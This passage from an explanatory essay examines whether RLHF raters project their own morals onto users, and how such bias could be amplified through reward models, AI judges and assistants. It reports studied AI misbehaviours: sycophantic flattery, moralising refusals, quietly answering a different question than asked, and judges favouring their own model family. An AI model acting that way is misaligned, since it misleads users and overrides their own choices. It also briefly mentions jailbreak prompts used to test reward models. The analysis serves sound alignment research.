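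*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), an earlier audit, measured how often different human values are expressed in three datasets. Five researchers coded 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by the value each one expressed, then trained a classifier to code the rest of that dataset and the other two. Values to do with seeking and having knowledge were by far the most common, while well-being, justice and rights were among the rarest. These counts describe the content of the examples, so they don't show that raters care more about information than about justice.

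Obi and colleagues analysed the replies that raters had rejected along with the ones they had chosen. For one of the other datasets, they took the first answer in each pair whether or not raters had preferred it. The audit therefore describes what people and models talked about rather than what raters preferred. Most requests to an assistant are for information, so most replies contain some. The researchers did find unethical replies that raters had chosen, but the choice alone doesn't show whether a rater approved of the reply, misunderstood the request, or had an even worse alternative.

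### Innocent and malicious requests

Safety raters often have to judge what a user intends, because a novelist and a poisoner can write the same prompt. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) gave raters 1,275 difficult prompts with no other context. For each prompt, raters wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve and labelled the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful.

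Some prompts went to more than one rater. After the team reduced the scale to "safe" or "harmful", these raters agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.55. Their labels matched the prompts' existing labels in 72% of cases. Most mismatches involved adversarial prompts, which are worded to disguise their aim, for example by putting a dangerous question into a story. The team had picked prompts that an automatic classifier was unsure about, so everyday requests should be easier to label.

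Unlike a simple comparison of replies, this form records what the rater thinks the user wants separately from how harmful she thinks the prompt is. If she describes a malicious aim that the user didn't have, she has misread the user. If she describes an innocent aim but marks the prompt as harmful, she may be applying a moral penalty or thinking of what other people could do with the answer, but she hasn't misread the user as malicious. However, nobody checked the descriptions with the people who wrote the prompts, and the published comparisons don't relate those descriptions to raters' morals.

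Raters seem to find intent hard to judge even with more context. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), raters reviewed whole tasks carried out by AI agents that operate a computer, and their agreement score was 0.453. They were unanimous less often on whether behaviour was truly harmful and whether a reworded instruction was still innocent than on the other two criteria. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of interpreting "implicit user intent" and harm in context. That difficulty could reflect anything from missing facts to moral disagreement.

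Moral views could also bias safety raters in either direction. As the story of the company chairman suggested, disapproval might make them too quick to see malice, while a belief in a good true self might lead them to excuse it. The agreement figures can't reveal either tendency because they don't show which way raters erred.

In some projects, the guidelines largely determine how raters interpret a query. Raters for *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) were told that a query may be malicious "even if it appears innocent on the surface". Their codebook defined malicious requests partly by topic, and included requests for private information such as someone's address. A rater who followed it might well label a woman's request for her estranged brother's address as malicious without thinking badly of her. The label would look like a harsh moral judgment to anyone who hadn't read the codebook. Raters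 were also told to consider the likely intent, which leaves room for their own views, but the labels don't show which instruction a rater relied on.

Comments in raters' own words can reveal more of their reasoning. Wang and colleagues showed 637 people AI-generated images with the prompts that produced them, asked them to rate the images for harm, and collected 5,372 optional comments. Many comments went beyond the categories the form asked about, which were bias, sexual content and violence. Raters wrote that images were frightening or disgusting, objected to a secretary's clothes, or worried that a child might fall from a roof. The wording of the guidelines also affected which images raters flagged and what moral reasons they gave, so moral language that seems spontaneous may partly echo the instructions.

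The team counted the moral reasons using a language model that tagged comments with six moral concerns, including care, loyalty and purity (a concern associated with disgust). Wang and colleagues say that purity affected raters' judgments beyond what the guidelines asked for. The comments about disgust support this claim, but the tagging is weak evidence for it. When the team tested the tagger on Reddit posts that trained people had already labelled, it found only 20% of the posts about purity, and only 31% of its purity tags were correct. It did best on care, where it found 42% of the posts.

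These comments show that safety raters bring moral and emotional reactions to their work. They don't show that raters misread what users wanted, because raters were judging how harmful an image was, not why someone had requested it. The prompts came from a collection designed to be adversarial, and a red-teamer who asks for a violent picture usually wants to find out whether the system will produce one. A rater who infers a taste for violence from such a request has misjudged the person, even if they understood what was requested.

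Wang and colleagues also asked raters how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Raters consistently expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves, by an amount that varied between demographic groups. In this task, at least, they did not simply assume that other people would react as they did. The study does not show whether they were right about other people, because it compared their guesses only with their own reactions.

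## How would biased labels change a reward model, an AI judge and the assistant?

If raters favour what they approve of, that bias must pass through a reward model before it affects users. A short calculation shows how a moderate bias in the labels could become a strong one in the assistant. The numbers are invented, because nobody knows whether real raters have this bias or how large it is.

### One rater and one comparison

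Suppose a rater compares two replies to user B, who has thought about her bonus and wants to travel. Reply 1 suggests sending the money to her parents, and reply 2 plans a trip. Three quantities determine how often the rater chooses reply 1:

- *du* is how much more B herself values reply 1 than reply 2, which is a negative number because she prefers the trip;
- *dm* is how much more the rater morally approves of reply 1;
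- *k* is the weight of that approval in the rater's choice.

chance of choosing reply 1 = σ(du + k × dm)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. Zero gives 50%, positive numbers give more and negative numbers give less. Without the moral term, this is the Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption behind reward models.

If B's preference is mild (du = −0.5), a rater with no moral bias (k = 0) chooses the transfer 38% of the time, since even fair raters make some noisy choices. If dm = 1 and k = 1, the sum becomes +0.5, and the rater chooses the transfer 62% of the time, even though B likes it less.

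The reward model is trained only on the raters' choices. Training adjusts the scores of the two replies until the difference between them predicts those choices, and a difference of +0.5 predicts that raters choose the transfer 62% of the time. The reward model therefore scores the transfer half a point above the trip, although B's own preference would put it half a point below.

User A, who wants to support her parents, makes a useful comparison.

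| User and rater | du | k × dm | Rater chooses the transfer | Reward difference learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, unbiased rater | −0.5 | 0 | 38% | −0.5 |
| B, biased rater | −0.5 | +1 | 62% | +0.5 |
| A, unbiased rater | +0.5 | 0 | 62% | +0.5 |
| A, biased rater | +0.5 | +1 | 82% | +1.5 |

The biased rater looks better than the unbiased one on A's request, so a developer who checked labels only against users like A would think the biased rater was unusually perceptive.

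If a user's preference is strong enough, the reward model will still rank the options correctly despite the bias. If B cared four times as much about the trip (du = −2), the biased rater would choose the transfer only 27% of the time, and the reward model would still score the trip higher, though by less than it should. The bias is most likely to reverse the ranking when the user's preference is mild, or when a rater can hardly detect it from her message.

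The formula also doesn't include the rater's reasons. If moral asymmetry and a moral penalty shift her choices equally, the reward model learns the same thing from either. The example would be one of projection if her own taste for travel, rather than moral approval, shaped her choices.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that raters' background beliefs can change their labels. It studies what people assume about the abilities of the system they are training. For example, a rater who trusts a self-driving car may prefer a short route along a cliff, while one who doesn't may prefer a longer route inland. When the researchers primed people to hold different beliefs about a system's abilities, their preferences changed significantly. The paper also proves, for a simplified case, an upper limit on how much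 a mistaken belief can worsen the trained system's performance, and this limit grows in proportion to the size of the mistake. A rater's belief about what a user wants might affect labels in a similar way, but the study did not test this.

### Adding more raters

With 100 labels from raters with the same bias, the measured proportion choosing the transfer would usually fall within about 10 percentage points of 62%. Collecting 10,000 labels would usually narrow that to within one point, which would make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

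Majority voting amplifies the bias. If each rater has a 62% chance of choosing the transfer, a panel of five will choose it about 72% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 90% of the time. Agreement among the raters also rises, so an ordinary quality check would rate these labels among the best in the dataset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about biases from raters' shared working conditions, which agreement checks don't remove because the raters make the same errors.

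Recruiting raters with opposing morals helps only partly. In the next table, some raters favour filial duty (k × dm = +1) and others think people should live for themselves (k × dm = −1). B's own preference is −0.5 throughout.

| Raters | Share choosing the transfer | Reward difference learned |
|---|---|---|
| No moral bias | 38% | −0.50 |
| Half favour each side | 40% | −0.40 |
| 80% favour filial duty | 53% | +0.14 |
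| Half favour each side, with views three times as strong | 48% | −0.09 |

If raters are evenly split, the reward model still gets the right answer but understates B's preference. The two biases don't cancel exactly because the logistic curve flattens toward its ends. Approval of filial duty raises the chance of choosing the transfer by 24 percentage points, while the opposite view lowers it by only 20. When both sides feel strongly, the labels barely reflect what B wants. Once more than about 72% of raters lean toward filial duty, the reward model favours the transfer.

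A developer who pools these labels usually discards the information about who gave them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include a rater's moral outlook and how she interprets "really wants".

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning combines such hidden differences using a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each reply by how often, on average, raters prefer it to each alternative. How much a reply matters to the people who want it has little effect on its rank. In their example, most users of a college-admissions assistant are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each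 lose one unit of value from seeing the information and the other 20% each gain ten. The average user gains 1.2 units, but four out of five comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

In their mathematics, the reward model still ranks replies correctly by average value to the raters if hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every reply. Moral views are unlikely to meet that condition, since they affect how raters judge a reply about parents far more than a reply about spreadsheet formulas. Even if they did, the average would describe the raters rather than B.

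The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater who wanted assistants to promote filial duty might have more influence by ranking replies strategically than honestly. Unlike moral asymmetry, this would be deliberate, but a developer would find it just as hard to see in the labels.

To test the effect on real data, the team used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The team then gave reward models pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful reply 52% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25% of the time, a rate that neither set of instructions had called for. These raters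 differed because of their instructions, not their morals, but the reward model had no information about which instructions lay behind each label.

### Why the labels can't identify the bias

In the table of users A and B, a biased rater labelling for B and an unbiased rater labelling for A both choose the transfer 62% of the time. A rater with half the bias would also choose it 62% of the time for a user who didn't care either way. More labels would make the estimate of the sum du + k × dm more precise, but they would never show how much of it came from the user.

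Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general version of this result. They imagined an observer who knows exactly how a person behaves in every situation and wants to work out her goals. Behaviour depends both on goals and on a "planner", their term for the skills, habits and biases that turn goals into actions. They showed that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is almost trivial, because any goal can be paired with a planner that ignores goals and always produces the observed behaviour.

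Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer can't work out what someone wants by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Someone who pursues a goal sensibly behaves exactly like someone with the opposite goal who gets everything backwards, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. To rule them out, the observer needs an assumption about what people want or how they go wrong, and can't get it from behaviour alone.

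Their theorem is about inferring a person's goals from her own actions, so applying it to raters takes a further step. But the problem has the same form, because a label combines what the user wants with whatever the rater adds or changes, and someone who sees only the label can separate the two in many ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues reached the related conclusion that, with hidden context, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which reply has the higher average value.

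People infer one another's goals every day, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share the assumptions needed to make these judgments. The experiments on the true self suggest that one of those assumptions may be that people deep down want what is good. If so, raters could agree about B because they all made the same moral assumption, and the reward model would learn that assumption too.

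High accuracy on new labels can't separate du from k × dm, because those labels would have the same bias. Separating them requires information from outside the labels, such as B's own answer.

### How training amplifies a small difference

The last stage of training favours replies that the reward model scores highly, but it also penalises the assistant for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the result that this training approximates. For two replies, it comes to:

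odds after training = odds before training × e^(reward difference / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the reward model change the assistant more. (Christian and colleagues multiply the reward by a constant, which is 1/β here.) Suppose β is 0.1 and the assistant was equally likely to suggest the transfer or the trip before training. Dividing the biased reward difference of +0.5 by β gives an exponent of 5, and e^5 is about 148. After training, the assistant would suggest the transfer to users like B about 148 times for every time it planned the trip.

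The raters chose the transfer only 62% of the time, about 1.6 times as often as the trip. Training makes that choice nearly certain. With unbiased labels, the reward difference would have been −0.5 and the odds 148 to 1 for the trip, so the bias changed the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

The result depends heavily on β and on the assistant's preferences before training. With β = 1, the final odds for the transfer would be the same 1.6 to 1 as among the raters. An assistant that was originally 1,000 times more likely to plan the trip would still prefer it by about 7 to 1 after training with β = 0.1. Real training only approximates the formula, and developers may stop it early. Amplification isn't a fault in itself, since it equally strengthens preferences that raters have judged correctly.

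Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes an assistant more likely to agree with its users. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if, among the replies the assistant already tends to give, those that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than the rest. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. By the same logic, moral advice should become more common if replies containing it score higher on average. But the sycophancy they studied would have the opposite effect on B's request, because raters who like to see an assistant agree with its user would reward it for supporting her trip.

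### Behaviour that users might notice

An assistant can write replies other than the two fixed ones. It could plan B's trip in full and add a paragraph suggesting she set some money aside for her parents. If the reward model has learned to score mentions of family duty highly, the extra paragraph may raise the score without losing the points for a good itinerary. Unrequested moral advice is therefore one of the more likely results of biased labels.

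The assistant might also answer a nobler question than the one B asked. If B asks how to spend a bonus on travel, it might explain how to budget for both a trip and a gift to her parents, or suggest a holiday near their home. B could find this harder to object to than a lecture, because the reply looks helpful and the assistant doesn't mention that it has answered a different question.

Different rater errors should affect the assistant in somewhat different ways. Moral asymmetry would train it to attribute the desire raters approve of to the user, for example by saying "it sounds as though family matters most to you". A moral penalty is more likely to produce replies that acknowledge the trip but discourage it or help with it badly. Projection would favour whatever raters enjoy, so raters who love travel could produce an assistant that nudges user A toward travelling. These are predictions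 based on how the labels arise, and a mixture of errors could easily make the effects hard to tell apart.

Assistants do moralise in some circumstances. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and examined how they refused. In 77% of cases, the models replied without doing what the prompt asked. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the request being harmful or wrong, 23% gave no reason, and 6% cited the model's own rules. Most refusals were blunt. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but the companies' newest models almost never did. Even for prompts about suicide and self-harm, around 40% of refusals described the request or the intent behind it as wrong.

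Some replies went further and made guesses about the person. When a prompt asked where to stab someone, one model suggested that a user having thoughts of harming others should see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues classed this as a form of empathy, but noted that it treats the request as a sign of psychological trouble. They also mentioned another way of not complying, in which a model reinterprets a request as a harmless one without telling the user.

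This doesn't show how often assistants moralise about a bonus, because the prompts were harmful by design, and most people would expect some disapproval of a request for help with stabbing. The study also didn't test why the models responded as they did.

### Other sources of an assistant's morals

An assistant that urged B to help her parents might have learned to do so from biased labels, or it might have picked up the tendency before any rater saw its replies. A reward model usually starts out as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of the values it learned from that text.

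They compared ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. A Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The ten-model comparison used 54 variations of such prompts, and the Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "friends" and "love", while the Llama-based ones tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills".

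The team then trained its own reward models on identical preference data. The gap between the two families narrowed early but levelled off about a third of the way through training, and it remained after some 77,000 comparisons. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, stayed different from both even after that many.

The choice between family and personal freedom is close to B's dilemma. Two developers could buy identical, unbiased labels and still get reward models that favor different uses of her bonus. However, most of the evidence comes from one-word answers to grand questions, and a reward model that scores the word "Love" highly might still score a travel plan fairly. The reward models the team trained itself were also small.

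*Value Drifts* (2025) traced how Llama and Qwen models acquired their values after pretraining, and found that the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers generally set those values. Later training on preferences rarely changed them much. If that holds for commercial assistants, biased comparisons may matter less than the calculation above suggests. Raters could still influence the assistant through the example answers, which people often write, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. A contractor who believed that B really wanted to help her parents could write a reply that said so.

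*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with 60 demographic groups, using questions from American opinion surveys. The models scored each possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare them with each group's answers. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the ranking of groups by how closely they matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting them to take a particular group's point of view did not overcome the pattern.

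A shared order of this kind could come from shared rater opinions or from similar pretraining text. Elle did not compare the reward models with the people who labelled their data. The reward models are also fairly old, and scoring an opinion highly isn't the same as attributing it to a user who doesn't hold it.

Studies of finished assistants have found a different political leaning. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to rate the wrongness of acts in 116 short scenarios that researchers had earlier given to a representative sample of Americans. Compared with those Americans, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. American liberals tend to differ from conservatives in a similar way. For most developers,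 the gap widened as models became larger and more capable.

The largest difference was on loyalty, so these models might be less likely than the average American to press filial duty on B. In one loyalty scenario, an employee joked with competitors about his company's bad year, which is rather different from neglecting one's parents. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly, but he couldn't tell which stage of training caused the differences.

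The simplest explanation for moralising refusals is that developers chose to train models that way. In Anthropic's 2022 data, some raters were told to prefer the less harmful reply, and a model that learned from their choices to decline violent requests was doing what its developer intended. Written policies, such as Anthropic's guidance against unrequested moral lectures, can have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues leave open whether the sterner tone of recent refusals was a design choice or a side effect of training for something else.

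Refusals of harmful requests are therefore weak evidence of bias among raters. Moral advice in reply to an innocent request would be stronger evidence, because no published policy calls for it. Even then, the advice might come from safety training that spread to requests it wasn't meant for, or from pretraining text that included many advice columns. The causes can also combine. For example, a reward model that inherited a preference for family could amplify raters' own slight preference for it.

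### Would an AI judge do better?

The formula for a biased rater also applies to AI judges, since a judge may have its own dm and k. If one model labels every comparison, its bias is the same throughout the dataset, and no group with an opposing bias offsets any of it.

The best recent evidence on whether AI judges can tell what users think of a reply comes from *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, drew on more than 70,000 interactions with a popular Chinese assistant. The correct answers came from users' reactions, such as pressing "dislike", complaining or repeating the question. In one test, 26 models judged 2,000 replies, half of which had satisfied the user.

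| Judge | Overall accuracy | Satisfied users detected | Dissatisfied users detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Judge trained on user feedback | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the 26 models, but it missed nearly two in five dissatisfied users. GPT-5.2 missed slightly fewer. All 26 predicted satisfaction too often. A judge that Hong and colleagues trained on about 17,000 examples of real feedback did better, especially at detecting dissatisfaction, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of first-party labels.

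The researchers also tried different instructions with five of the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or supplying examples didn't reliably help. Asking the model to describe the user from the conversation before judging the reply raised accuracy by an average of 4.54 percentage points. In the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, imagining another person's perspective didn't make people more accurate, but they often had little new information. Most conversations in UXBench had several turns, so an AI judge could base its description on what the user had written.

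None of this tests moral bias, because Hong and colleagues removed sexual, violent and other harmful content, and the most common fault in the disliked replies was excessive length. A "dislike" also records a momentary reaction, which may differ from what the user would endorse on reflection. Human raters did not take the same test, so we can't tell from the results whether AI judges understand users better than people do.

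UXBench also found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when judging pairs of replies, preferred those from their own model families 75–84% of the time, although Claude Opus 4.7 tended to underrate its own. This bias could matter for moral questions because a judge and an assistant from the same family may share moral assumptions as well as style. The judge would then be less likely to detect when the assistant had attributed those assumptions to a user.

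An AI judge could in theory set its own values aside and adopt the user's. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) tested something similar in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, hundreds of invented identities with different ages, religions, jobs and countries, then had the models answer questionnaires about morals and values in those roles. On harm and fairness, about 90% of the answers fell on two neighbouring points of a six-point scale, whatever the identity. Answers about loyalty, authority and purity varied more. In a smaller analysis of three models, the importance given to tradition ranged from 2.48 for non-religious identities to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians.

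Some of that stability may be accurate, because people of most backgrounds would agree that hurting a defenceless animal is terrible. The variation may partly reflect stereotypes, since plenty of Orthodox Christians care little for tradition. The models are also old, but if newer judges behave similarly, they might adapt more easily to a user's unusual views about family or religion than to her unusual views about harm. They could also misjudge B by assuming that a woman of her religion or nationality must want to support her parents, even after she has said otherwise.

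Refusals would be a good place to look for moral bias in AI judges, because votes on LMArena show that users strongly dislike refusals. If an AI judge scored ethical refusals higher than users do, an assistant trained on its scores would learn to refuse more often and to give moral reasons for it. A particular request might deserve a refusal, but a score that reflects that judgment is a poor measure of what the user wanted.

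## Should a rater's moral view count at all?

Suppose raters do mistake their own moral views for what users want, and an assistant has learned from them to treat user B as someone who, deep down, wants to look after her parents. A rater could admit this and see nothing wrong with it, because the parents may get some money and B may end up glad she helped. Whether the rater has wronged B depends on what should decide how an assistant treats her. It could be what B says she wants, what she would endorse on reflection, what is good for her, or what morality requires for the sake of other people.

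### The user's own say

The simplest view is that B decides. She has to live with the choice, and she knows far more about her life than a stranger reading a few lines of text.

The economist Robert Sugden has made a similar argument against "nudging", which means arranging options so that people tend to choose a better one, such as by putting fruit ahead of cake in a canteen. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*, promised to make people better off "as judged by themselves", not as judged by whoever arranges the options. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden examined how they used the claim that people want this kind of help. Replying to Sunstein's objections, Sugden (2017) restated his main charge that the book switches between two interpretations of "as judged by themselves" and would have been less persuasive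 if it had kept to either.

The phrase can refer to what people say about their own choices or to what a planner thinks they would say if they weren't tired, tempted or badly informed, and it could easily shift between the two. Economists who work out preferences in the planner's way are said to "purify" them. They remove the supposed effects of inattention or weak self-control and treat what is left as what the person truly prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argued that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which they consider psychologically and philosophically unsound.

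A rater who believes that people have a good true self looks for a good person underneath someone's choices, much as the economist looks for a rational one. Both set aside their best evidence, which is what the person says and does, and the rater may then fall back on her own idea of a decent person.

Defenders of purification reply that an assistant can notice conflicts among a person's own attitudes without imagining an inner agent. If B asks for the cheapest flight and also says she can't leave before June, an assistant can point out that the cheapest flight leaves in May. This corrects B by her own standards, and she would probably see the mistake at once. People who believe that B should decide can accept corrections like this. They have more trouble when B says one thing on Friday night and another on Monday morning, because both statements are hers and the assistant still has to choose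 which to follow.

### What she would endorse on reflection

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers a way to choose between conflicting desires. It relies on second-order desires, particularly a person's wish that one of her desires be the one she acts on. His example is an addict who craves a drug, also wants to stay off it, and wants the second desire to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt thinks the addict acts against his own will if he takes the drug anyway. For users A and B, this test gives the same answers as reflective endorsement, provided each wants her belief, rather than the pull, to guide what she does.

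Frankfurt did not require the winning desire to be good. He also described a willing addict, who is happy with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. A rater who follows Frankfurt therefore has to accept a selfish answer as readily as a generous one.

Suppose B gives in to the pull on payday and asks the assistant to send her whole bonus to her parents. For Frankfurt, this is a lapse, just as booking a flight would be for A. A rater who wants the assistant to check with A before booking, but not with B before sending the money, is probably judging by which action she herself approves of.

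In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson raised a well-known objection to Frankfurt's theory. He asked why a desire about desires should represent a person any more than her other desires do, since she could reflect on that desire and reject it too.

B may not have thought it over yet, which is a more practical difficulty for raters. The rater then has to guess what B would conclude, and the answer may depend on how long B thinks and whom she talks to. An evening with her parents could lead her to a different conclusion from an evening with a friend just back from Peru. Her preferences may even be too vague for there to be an answer until she makes up her mind. A rater who imagines B's reflection has to supply the reasons, and may well choose the ones she finds persuasive herself. Sugden's complaint about planners would then apply to the rater too.

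If B has already said that she thought about it and wants to travel, the label "parents" is wrong whether the standard is what she says she wants or what she endorses on reflection.

### Concern for the user's good

People often like replies that are bad for them, so a developer who relies only on users' approval may train an assistant to flatter. Raters who care about what is good for users could help correct this.

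There is good evidence that assistants flatter. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

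The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after flattery than after criticism.

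| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrels, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrels, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrels | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These are mostly stated intentions, but the team also looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. After criticism, 75% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattery. Even so, participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering source more and were more willing to use it again.

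The experiments can't show how much of this came from flattery, because they had no neutral condition. The instructions, published in a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some of the difference may come from people giving way to unfair criticism. The researchers also chose ambiguous kinds of quarrel for the live chats, and nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants who grew surer of themselves may have been right, and some who became willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

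Outside raters may correct flattery less than one might hope. Participants in the imagined quarrels also preferred the flattering reply, though the problem was someone else's and they were taking that person's point of view. Raters do something close to this when told to rate a conversation as if they were the user.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for harm in about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In some of the most worrying conversations, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" about a relationship, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. Users who handed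 moral questions to Claude in this way rarely pushed back.

Nobody asked these users what they valued. Instead, one Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the *potential* for distortion in the rest from "none" to "severe". For values, this meant how far the user had handed moral judgments over to the assistant. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations. The model matched that person's ratings exactly 74% of the time and to within one level 96% of the time. This shows that the model could apply the researchers' definitions fairly well, but not that it could identify which judgments were authentic.

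Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. But they could detect this only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, and they had no confirmed examples to test their method on. They did find people who had sent messages drafted by Claude and regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

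In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, approval was above average for conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was lower when users seemed to have acted against their own values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret. Ordinary preference training may not solve the problem. The team wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among Claude's answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general.

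Both studies suggest that a user's approval is a poor guide to what is good for her, but neither supports a rater who would steer B toward her parents. Sharma and colleagues think that people have to discover their values for themselves, and they warn against an AI that "substitutes its own value judgments for the user's, however well-intentioned". They make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first.

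A rater who is concerned for B's good has a reason to say openly that a reply flatters her, or that the trip would leave her unable to pay her rent. The claim about rent requires facts about B's finances, which she hasn't mentioned. And if the trip would hurt B, the label "parents" hides the problem, because a developer who reads it will think that B's wishes and interests agree, when the rater was worried because they don't.

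### Limits for the sake of other people

A third user, C, asks for the new address of a former partner who has cut off contact with him. He writes that he has thought about it for weeks and wants to frighten her, so on reflection he endorses his desire for the address. An assistant might refuse for his own good, since he could end up in prison, but that would be an odd main reason, because the woman's safety matters even if nobody catches him.

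Moral limits on what an assistant may do are most clearly justified when they prevent harm to others. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person to prevent harm to others, but not solely for that person's own good. Sharma and colleagues similarly excluded users with malicious intent from their analysis because they did not think an assistant should empower those users' harmful aims.

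Such a limit works best as an open rule that the developer publishes and applies to everyone. The assistant shouldn't present it as an insight into the user. It can refuse to help C find someone who has cut off contact without claiming to know what he is like deep down. Suppose instead that a rater thinks C really wants forgiveness, and prefers a reply that offers to help him write an apology. That reply might do some good. But if the rater records forgiveness as what C wants, the reward model may learn to treat requests for an address as requests for something else, even when a user needs the address to organise a funeral.

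B's parents are arguably third parties too, since they lose money if she travels. But she doesn't harm them by keeping her own earnings, and strangers usually shouldn't enforce a duty to support one's parents. Their claim would be stronger if B had promised them the money for rent. An assistant might then reasonably mention the promise, but B would still want to travel.

| What decides | B, who has thought it over and wants to travel | C, who wants the address |
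|---|---|---|
| The user's own say | Plan the trip | No reason to refuse |
| Reflective endorsement | Plan the trip | No reason to refuse |
| The user's good | Plan the trip, with a warning if the facts call for one | Perhaps refuse, for his own sake |
| Open limits that protect others | Plan the trip | Refuse, for the woman's sake |

The four views differ on C, but none supports saying that B really wants to help her parents or that C really wants forgiveness. A rater who disapproves of both requests can mark down the reply to C because it endangers someone, and she can say she thinks B is being selfish. These are honest moral judgments, and a developer can accept or reject them as such.

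### How users take refusals and second-guessing

Openly stated limits lead to refusals, and some will affect people with innocent reasons for asking. In the user study for *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 Americans played users with an innocent or malicious motive and rated prewritten replies. They liked full compliance best whichever motive they were playing, so developers can't use users' approval to decide when to refuse.

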